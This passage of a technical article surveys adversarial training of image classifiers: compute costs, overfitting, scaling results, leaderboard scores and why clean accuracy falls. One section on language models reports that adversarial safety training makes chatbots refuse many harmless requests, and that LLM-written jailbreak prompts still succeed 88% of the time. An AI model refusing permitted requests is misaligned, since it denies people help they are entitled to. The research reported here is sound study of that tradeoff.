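The true ratio is a little lower, at 9 for a 10-step attack, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A backward pass in training carries the gradient back through the layers and computes the gradient for each weight, and these two jobs take roughly equal compute. An attack step needs only the first job. If a forward pass and each of these jobs take one unit of compute, a standard update takes 3 units and an attack step takes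 2. Ten attack steps plus an update then take 23 units, or 7.7 times the standard amount. Bartoldson and colleagues also train on the unaltered image at each update, which adds 3 units and brings the ratio to 8.7.

Adversarial training also works best with large networks and a great many images, so the total computation grows by far more than a factor of 9. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best CIFAR-10 model. By the usual rule of thumb, that is at least a fortieth of the computation needed to train a language model with 6.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

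### The first results

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network against 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3. With standard training, the same network classified 99.2% of unaltered test digits correctly but only 6.4% of FGSM examples. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

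CIFAR-10 was much harder. The best network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% on FGSM examples, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% when that attack ran for 20 steps. Attacks made without access to the network's weights were less effective. PGD examples made on a separately trained copy reduced accuracy to 64.2%, and those made on a standard network reduced it only to 86.0%. RobustBench lists the model at 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two points below the original 20-step result.

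Network size mattered more than in standard training. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had only two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned nothing useful against PGD, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily as the networks grew. For the same reason, the researchers made a standard residual network ten times as wide for CIFAR-10.

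### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

K determines most of the computation, so "fast" adversarial training sets K = 1, replacing PGD with a single FGSM step from a random starting point. Each update then needs two forward and two backward passes instead of 11 of each. The danger is catastrophic overfitting, in which training seems to go well for a while and then the network suddenly loses nearly all its resistance to PGD, while its accuracy on FGSM examples stays high or even rises.

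FGSM normally tests each image at a single corner of the allowed box, and Mądry and colleagues observed that a network can overfit to these examples. Suppose that, along the direction of the FGSM step, the loss is 0.1 at the original image, 2.0 halfway to the edge of the box, and 0.1 again at the edge. FGSM jumps to the edge and misses the peak, which PGD finds by taking small steps. Training on the FGSM example lowers the loss at the edge but not at the peak. This is gradient masking again, caused this time by the training itself. It is less likely with smaller budgets because the loss is often close to linear over a small box, so FGSM and PGD find much the same perturbations.

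A random start makes the perturbations more varied but doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. One precaution is to run PGD on a few batches during training and go back to earlier weights if accuracy against it drops sharply. Another remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradient at an image points in a different direction from the gradient at a random point nearby, which discourages the kind of bump described above.

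"Free" adversarial training also saves time, by using the same backward pass to make the adversarial example and update the model, since one pass can supply the gradients for both pixels and weights (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*). It repeats each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and goes through the training set fewer times to compensate. A third method, YOPO (You Only Propagate Once), avoids most full backward passes by using an approximation based on the network's first layer.

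RobustBench lists these AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-34-10 is a 34-layer network ten times as wide as the basic design, and PreActResNet-18 is much smaller.

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Free | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| YOPO | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.20% | 44.83% |
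| Fast | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| Fast with GradAlign | PreActResNet-18 | 79.84% | 43.93% |

The shortcuts came close to the original result, and YOPO slightly exceeded it. All five are now near the bottom of the leaderboard because later methods gained robustness by using more computation in training.

### Robust overfitting

A slower kind of overfitting also affects training with PGD. Rice, Wong and Kolter described it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training, typically soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then declines while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In standard training, by contrast, a network can often keep training long after fitting its training set without getting worse on new images.

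The usual remedy is early stopping. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version, which sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40 steps of PGD after every epoch (one pass through the training set), and keeps the weights that did best. Rice and colleagues argued that early stopping alone could match the gains of nearly all the more elaborate training methods published since Mądry's. On RobustBench, Rice and colleagues' model has a robust accuracy of 53.42%, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, a leading alternative from 2019. Their network was twice as wide, however, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of early stopping.

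Other remedies make it harder for the network to memorise its training images. Weight averaging keeps a running mean of the weights over many updates. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct label slightly below 1 and shares the remainder among the other labels. In one series of runs by Wu and colleagues, a smoothing of 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 70.52% to 71.07%. They trained on 50 million generated images and kept the final weights, without early stopping. Robust overfitting seems to be a much smaller problem with that many images.

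### Larger networks and more images

Most of the progress since 2018 has come from scale. Entries on the RobustBench leaderboard usually differ in several ways at once, but a few pairs isolate one factor fairly well. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) contributed two versions of WideResNet-70-16. Robust accuracy rose from 57.14% with CIFAR-10 alone to 65.87% with additional training photographs, and clean accuracy rose from 85.29% to 91.10%.

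Generated images can serve the same purpose. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million of them to train three networks of increasing size, which reached 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10% robust accuracy. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) raised the largest network's robust accuracy to 70.69% with half as many images, made by a better diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step).

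Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in the training mix. They used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. Transformers overfit easily on small datasets. Theirs had a robust accuracy of 56.85% against 40 steps of PGD when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images. This rose to 73.77% when nine-tenths of the images were generated, and was still 73.56% when all of them were. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to about 94%.

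How far can this go? Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are constants found by fitting. To account for image quality, they multiplied B and E by powers of (1 + FID). FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, and a perfect score is 0. The FIDs of their seven datasets ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

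Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a separate model to their training curves to estimate how best to use more computing. With good generated images, the best use of ten times as much computing is to train a network about 3.6 times as large on about 2.7 times as many images. With the worst images, the figures are 5.4 and 1.9, since adding poor images helps less. Following such guidelines, they trained a network a third the size of the previous record holder, using the same amount of computing for training, and beat it by about one point.

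The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues then showed attacked images to people in a small study and estimated that human accuracy was also around 90%, because in about a tenth of cases the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. If so, part of the remaining error arises because the test counts the original label as correct even when a perturbation of 8/255 has changed what a CIFAR-10 picture shows.

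Reaching human-level accuracy by scale alone would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the largest training run in the study. The exact number is unreliable because it extrapolates so far beyond the data, but this approach would be impractical even if the estimate were a thousand times too high.

### The highest scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's survey of July 2026 is 75.28% on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean accuracy, achieved by *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies an adversarially trained network. Before each activation function, MeanSparse compares each feature with its channel's average over the training set. If the difference is smaller than a chosen fraction of the standard deviation, it replaces the feature with the average. This is meant to block small variations that an attacker could exploit.

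But the function MeanSparse uses is flat around the average, so its gradient there is zero, which can cause gradient masking. RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks and publishes a "best known" robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack score. When evaluators used BPDA to get around the flat part, MeanSparse's score fell to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the unmodified network underneath it, the best one from Bartoldson and colleagues.

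The same thing happened with the two other networks below. Each time, the stronger attack brought MeanSparse below the score of the unmodified network.

| Underlying network | Dataset | Unmodified | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

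These figures, from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists, are no evidence that MeanSparse adds robustness. RobustBench therefore ranks the unmodified networks first on both lists, with clean accuracies of 93.68% on CIFAR-10 and 75.22% on CIFAR-100.

A transformer not listed on the leaderboard has done better. The larger model from Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with 95.76% clean accuracy, and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, with 82.45% clean accuracy. Much of the gain came from longer training. A smaller transformer scored 71.31% after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000, and the larger model trained for 10,000. At the reported speed, that takes nearly two days on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. These scores come from AutoAttack alone. The model has no component as obviously suspicious as MeanSparse's flat function, so 74.97% is probably the best available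 figure for CIFAR-10, but an adaptive attack might still lower it.

Even the best networks remain far from human vision by another measure. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, so it includes a vast number of images that look like noise. Real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, but even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than the photographs. This correlation doesn't establish that shrinking the set would make a network robust.

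### ImageNet

On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, the 30 models in Bunzel's survey average 46.69% robust accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached the best result in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, with 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, up from the previous record of 59.6%, and 83.9% clean accuracy. They trained a transformer with about a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images, using the captions in place of labels.

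They reduced the compute needed by splitting training into two stages. The long first stage uses shrunken images and weak attacks, and the short second stage uses full-sized images and three-step PGD. Without these savings, training the largest model would have taken about 20 times as much compute. On a smaller transformer, using a one-step attack in the first stage gave a final robust accuracy of 52.5%. Using three-step attacks doubled that stage's compute and gave the same accuracy. Catastrophic overfitting was evidently not a problem here, perhaps because the perturbation budget was small and the second stage used a stronger attack.

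Larger networks needed more images before their size improved robustness much. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained on the standard 1.28 million ImageNet images, their second-largest type of network was only 0.2 points more robust than one about half its size. With ten times as many images and a longer run, the advantage grew to 2.2 points.

### Updating only some of the weights

Most laboratories can't train at this scale. Adversarially fine-tuning a network that has already had standard training takes less compute. In October 2026, Wang, Ding and Wang proposed updating only about 5% of the weights during fine-tuning. Their method, Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning (SAFT), runs one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients on attacked images, then freezes the rest.

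In one transformer, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting them to zero after adversarial fine-tuning reduced robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.48%. Zeroing the top 5% also reduced clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these weights matter for more than robustness.

On CIFAR-10, SAFT gave this transformer 41.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than the 41.16% from updating every weight, but clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. On two other transformers, SAFT's robust accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower than from updating every weight, and its clean accuracy was about 5 points lower. SAFT had higher robust accuracy on all three than LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune large models with limited compute.

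SAFT reduced peak memory use from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, about 15%, because the computer no longer has to store gradients and optimiser data for the frozen weights. Each update still took 1.11 seconds, compared with 1.12 before, because the computer still has to run the attack and compute the full gradient. SAFT could help someone whose model barely exceeds the memory of their graphics card, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for the K attack steps, which is the largest part of training.

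### Other norms, budgets and photographs

All these scores apply to one norm and one budget, and a network can do much worse under others. Wang, Li and colleagues compared ImageNet networks trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. They tested each network under that budget, an ℓ2 budget of 2, and an ℓ1 budget of 75 (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes).

| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
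|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| Billion-parameter transformer | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Changing each of the image's 150,528 colour values by 4/255 would add up to about 2,361, over 30 times the ℓ1 budget of 75. But the ℓ1 attacker can concentrate the change, for example by turning 75 values from 0 to 1, and the network never trained on anything like that. ConvNeXt-B loses more than half its robust accuracy. The largest model holds up much better, particularly under ℓ2, so scale seems to bring some protection against attacks not used in training.

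An attack that exceeds the training budget can be just as damaging, as with the MNIST network in the previous section. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, therefore tests each model on 14 combinations of norm and budget instead of one.

Robustness also depends on the test images. Wang, Ding and Wang tested their fully fine-tuned transformer on CIFAR-10.1, a set of images that other researchers had collected to resemble CIFAR-10's. Clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 72.80%. Robust accuracy, with the same attack and budget, fell from 43.60% to 25.05%.

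## How much clean accuracy is lost

Researchers usually express the cost of adversarial training as a gap:

Δ = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of a reference model

A negative gap means that the robust model makes more mistakes than the standard model on unaltered inputs. The size of the gap depends heavily on which standard model is used for comparison. For example, the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues lists an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The gap is −2.3 points against the standard WideResNet-28-10 on the same leaderboard (94.78%), −3.6 points against the 96.0% that "Wide Residual Networks" reported for the architecture, and −7.1 points against the best standard classifier of any design (99.50%).

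Comparing the clean accuracy of standard and adversarially trained models with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Someone choosing a classifier for a product has no reason to stick to one architecture, so the gap in clean accuracy between an adversarially trained model and the best standard model of any architecture may matter more to them.

### VanillaBench

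Papers on robust models seldom report the accuracy of any standard model for comparison. Bunzel built VanillaBench to supply several such references for each of the 186 models on RobustBench's four main lists. The best standard accuracy on each dataset, the median, and the median of the top ten come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. Another reference is the accuracy of the best standard model published by the end of the robust model's year. The last is the accuracy of a standard model with the same architecture, or a similar one if nobody had published a figure for the same one.

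The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points.

| List | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only | Gap to median standard model | Gap to best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | −7.6 | −7.9 | −11.4 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.1 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | −17.5 | −14.0 | −24.3 | −29.5 |
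| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | −8.5 | −8.5 | −9.5 | −17.9 |

Using the best model of the same year hardly changes the last column, because standard accuracy on these datasets stopped rising early. The CIFAR-10 record of 99.50% was set in 2020, and the ImageNet record of 91.0% in 2022.

These averages include many old and weak models. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list, one model is 54.8 points below the best standard model. The closest is 4.3 points below, and it mixes a robust network with a standard one. The ten models with the highest robust accuracy on each list do better than average. For these, Bunzel took the median over standard models without extra training data.

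| List | Mean clean accuracy of the top ten | Gap to median standard model | Gap to best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.65% | −5.1 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 93.80% | −4.9 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 74.87% | −15.1 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 77.94% | −4.6 | −13.1 |

Larger networks and more training images tend to raise both clean and robust accuracy, so the most robust models are not the ones that lose the most clean accuracy.

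The gap has also narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the robust models published in 2019 were on average 25.0 points below the best standard model of that year, and those published in 2024 were 13.7 points below. On CIFAR-10 the mean gap was 14.9 points in 2020, 6.3 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024.

No model in VanillaBench is more recent than 2024. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' 2025 transformer is 3.7 points below the record but beats the leaderboard's standard WideResNet-28-10. On ImageNet, the billion-parameter transformer from the previous section is 7.1 points below the record but 1.3 points above the median standard model. A large robust model can now be more accurate on ordinary images than a smaller standard one.

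### How reliable the references are

Of the 184 architecture matches, 94 are approximations, all on the CIFAR lists. For instance, Bunzel compares WideResNet-70-16 with WideResNet-40-8, a shallower network half as wide. WideResNet-40-8 has a standard accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10, lower than the 96.0% of WideResNet-28-10. WideResNet-70-16 is much larger than both, so the reference is probably too low, which makes the loss look too small. One robust WideResNet-70-16 on the ℓ2 list is even 0.4 points more accurate than its reference, while every robust model with an exact match on that list is at least 0.8 points less accurate than its reference.

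The CIFAR-100 figures seem to contain a mistake in the other direction. Bunzel puts the most robust model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its matched reference. That reference must be 95.34%, which is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The largest matched gap on the list, 34.48 points, implies the same reference. RobustBench lists six CIFAR-100 models with this architecture. If all six have the wrong reference, replacing it with the 80.75% that Bunzel gives for WideResNet-28-10 would reduce the mean gap from 17.5 points to about 15.2. The figure of 14.0 for exact matches is more trustworthy, although it is based on only ten models.

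All 30 ImageNet matches count as exact, even though several of the robust networks have redesigned first layers and one entry combines two different networks.

Differences in training data also distort the comparison. *Rethinking RobustBench*, by Pan, Tang and colleagues, points out that models trained on huge synthetic datasets increasingly dominate the leaderboard. A standard network trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images is a weak reference for a robust one trained on 50 million generated images, so the gap between them understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. On ImageNet, the gap to the best standard model overstates the loss, because CoCa, which holds the record, trained on billions of outside images, while nearly all the robust models used no extra data. VanillaBench has a separate reference for models without extra data, but the best accuracy there is also 91.0%, so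 the filter evidently failed to remove CoCa.

Some of the figure captions contradict the tables. One says no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean is 87.49%. Another puts the top-ten median for standard ImageNet models at 93.58%, which is higher than the record. The tables agree with RobustBench's lists where the two overlap, so the captions are probably left over from an earlier draft.

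Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, training two small networks both normally and adversarially on the same images, without extra data. On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.57% to 84.03%, and that of a MobileNet-v2 from 93.35% to 82.30%. On CIFAR-100, both networks lost about 18 points. The two kinds of training also differed in length and in how the researchers chose the final weights, but a loss of 10 or 11 points on CIFAR-10 is a reasonable estimate for a small network without extra data. The leaderboard's average loss is smaller because many of its networks are larger or were trained on more images.

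### A deployment example

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images, and an attacker perturbs some of them within the budget. The table uses RobustBench's figures to compare standard and robust versions of two networks.

| | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, standard and robust | 94.78% and 92.44% | 76.52% and 64.02% |
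| Robust accuracy, standard and robust | 0% and 67.31% | 0% and 34.96% |
| Errors with no attacks, standard and robust | 522 and 756 | 2,348 and 3,598 |
| With 100 images attacked: extra errors on the other 9,900 | 232 | 1,238 |
| With 100 images attacked: errors avoided on those 100 | 67 | 35 |
| Attack rate at which the totals are equal | 3.4% | 26.3% |

The last row follows from a short formula. If L is the loss of clean accuracy and R is the gain in robust accuracy, the two networks make equally many errors when the share of attacked images is

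q = L / (L + R)

At an attack rate of 1%, the robust CIFAR-10 network makes about 164 more errors in total than the standard one. At 5%, it makes about 114 fewer. Replacing the standard network with the 99.50% classifier in this comparison raises the break-even attack rate from 3.4% to 9.5%, assuming that classifier also fails on every attacked image.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true where somebody has a motive to attack. At an attack rate of 1%, the robust CIFAR-10 network is the better choice if an error caused by an attacker does at least 3.4 times as much damage as an ordinary one. For the ImageNet network, the damage would have to be about 35 times as great. That condition could hold for a system that controls access to a building, but it might not for a spam filter.

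The calculation also assumes that the attacker picks images at random. A real attacker can try many images and use whichever works, so the robust network may prevent fewer errors than the table suggests. But some attackers may give up when their first attempts fail.

### Some classes lose much more than others

When average accuracy falls by 10 points, accuracy on one class can fall much further. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so the differences between classes are not due to a shortage of examples.

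| Class | Clean error, standard training | Clean error, adversarial training | Rise in points | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 17.3% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 33.6% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 65.7% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 59.2% |

The cat class loses the most clean accuracy and gains the least robustness. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern five years later. Their ResNet-18 lost 10.5 points of clean accuracy on average, but its accuracy on the worst class fell by 22.4 points, from 86.30% to 63.90%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst tenth of the classes fell from 53.80% to 29.30%.

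Xu and colleagues explain this with a model of two classes, one of which is harder to classify because it is more spread out. In a version with a single input value, suppose the easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The threshold that minimises clean error is −0.34, and it misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. An attacker who can change each input by up to 1 can shift every input towards the other class, which has the same effect as moving the means to −1 and 1. The best threshold against this attack is 0.24, which is closer to the hard class's mean. On unaltered inputs, this threshold lowers the error on the easy class to 1.3% but raises the error on the hard class to 18.9%.

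This can only be part of the explanation, because the easy class benefits in the toy model, whereas the real network also got worse at recognising cars and ships. The table suggests, more simply, that the hard classes lose more points largely because they had more errors to begin with. Adversarial training multiplied the error by 3.1 for cats, 2.7 for dogs, 3.4 for cars and 1.8 for ships. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) similarly found that standard models already have gaps between classes and that adversarial training tends to widen them.

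The choice between absolute and relative measures also matters for robustness. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, estimated the size of the smallest perturbation that would change the predicted label for each class. Among 17 robust CIFAR-10 models, cats were the weakest class in 13 and dogs in the other four. The gap between the strongest and weakest classes tended to be larger in more robust models, which Shah and colleagues take as evidence of a conflict between robustness and fairness. But their relative measure of inequality, a version of the Gini coefficient, was mostly lower in more robust models. It was 0.105 for the model with the highest overall score and 0.327 for one with about a quarter of that score.

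Giving the hard classes more weight during training can raise accuracy on those classes but lower the average. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, worst-class adversarial training (WAT) raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy on the worst class from 63.90% to 69.40%, but average clean accuracy fell from 84.03% to 81.07%.

### Language models

Researchers have adapted adversarial training to teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests however an attacker words them. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, but a language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Continuous adversarial training uses PGD to perturb these embeddings, while latent adversarial training perturbs the activations inside the network. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) defines the inner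 loss for a harmful request x as log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ). The attack chooses δ to raise this loss, and the weight update lowers it. A second term penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour on ordinary conversations.

The main drawback is that the model refuses more harmless requests, while its general knowledge barely declines. Hu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Its compliance score fell from 0.660 to 0.464 after training with perturbed embeddings and to 0.444 with perturbed activations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 0.638 to 0.637 and 0.619, respectively. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) used 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they sound alarming. The original model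 refused 53% of them, and a model with latent adversarial training refused almost all. Models refuse ordinary questions much less often. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), one model trained on perturbed embeddings refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions, and the others refused at most 20. The protection is also incomplete. In Hu and colleagues' tests, training on perturbed embeddings cut the success rate of one standard attack on Llama-3-8B from 39% to 4%, but an attack that used another language model to write natural-sounding prompts still succeeded 88% of the time.

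## Why clean accuracy falls

An attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so a classifier's clean accuracy can never be lower than its robust accuracy, and a perfectly robust classifier would make no mistakes on ordinary images either. Adversarial training might even improve clean accuracy, since it gives the model extra, difficult examples. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that it does when training images are scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but that the standard model overtook the adversarially trained one as they added more images.

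Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Some think the data make a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness unavoidable, in which case no improvement in training will remove the loss. Others think an accurate and robust classifier exists, but current networks are too simple to represent it or current training sets are too small to learn it from.

### A conflict in the data

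Tsipras and colleagues invented a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

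An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. Their average then has a mean of −0.03y and points to the wrong label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

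A cleverer combination of the features cannot escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

whenever the budget is at least 2η. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy cannot have more than 19% robust accuracy.

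To see where the 19 comes from, consider 10,000 inputs. In 500 of them the strong feature is wrong, and the weak features, taken together, point the other way. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features in at least 400 of these 500 cases, or 80%. Now the attacker reverses the weak features of all 10,000 inputs. In 9,500 of them the strong feature is right and the weak ones point the other way, and these inputs look exactly like the 500 did. The classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most 1,900 right, which is 19% of the total. (If it makes all its 100 clean mistakes among the 500, it gets none of the remaining attacked inputs right.)

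More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. For linear classifiers and slightly stronger weak features, Tsipras and colleagues proved that minimising the adversarial loss gives a classifier with accuracy p on both clean and attacked inputs. This classifier loses almost five points of clean accuracy because robustness in this problem requires it, not because of a flaw in adversarial training.

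One objection is that people recognise photographs accurately and are hardly affected by small perturbations, which suggests that the robust features of a photograph are much more than 95% reliable. Tsipras and colleagues reply that the best models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. A model that could not use those features would lose that advantage.

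### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in real images. They define a feature as a function f from an input to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, meaning that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] is positive, meaning that the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst δ for each input. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, the strong feature's correlation with the label is 0.90 before the attack and 0.84 after it. A weak feature's correlation falls from 0.03 to −0.03, so it is useful but not robustly useful.

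In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target label at random, and added a small perturbation that made a standard model predict the target. They then labelled the altered image with the target. To a person the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat" or "ship". They trained a new network on this dataset in the standard way, and it classified ordinary, correctly labelled images with good accuracy. Only the perturbations connected the training images to their labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of cats and ships.

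In a harsher version, every image in a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would systematically mislabel the test images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that networks learn the fragile features even in this case, where the robust features contradict them.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. For each image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained model produced nearly the same activations for both. Standard training on the adjusted images gave a model with good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they used a standard model to make the adjustments, the model trained on those images had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

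Finding faint but predictive signals doesn't require an attack. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained standard networks on some of the components.

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy, standard network |
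|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All except the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

The last 1,024 components carry information about the label, but they vary so little that a small perturbation can swamp them. When Prach and Lampert kept the first 16 components and those after the 512th, a standard network reached 86% accuracy, but a robust one had a robust accuracy of only 35%, compared with 10% for guessing.

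Robust networks seem to give up such signals. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) cites a finding by Elimadi that robust models represent fewer features than standard ones and that the missing features are mostly non-robust.

Fragile features do not account for every adversarial example. Some exploit what *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls "adversarial bugs", which are flaws specific to one set of weights, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that this can happen. The gap in the argument that matters more for clean accuracy is that the experiments show fragile features help a classifier, but not that an accurate classifier needs them. In the invented problem, the robust feature is only 95% reliable by construction, but nobody knows how accurate a photograph classifier could be using robust features alone.

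### Networks that are too simple

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) assumes that an accurate and robust image classifier exists, since people appear to classify images both accurately and robustly. He suggests that such a classifier may have to be more complex than the ones researchers train.

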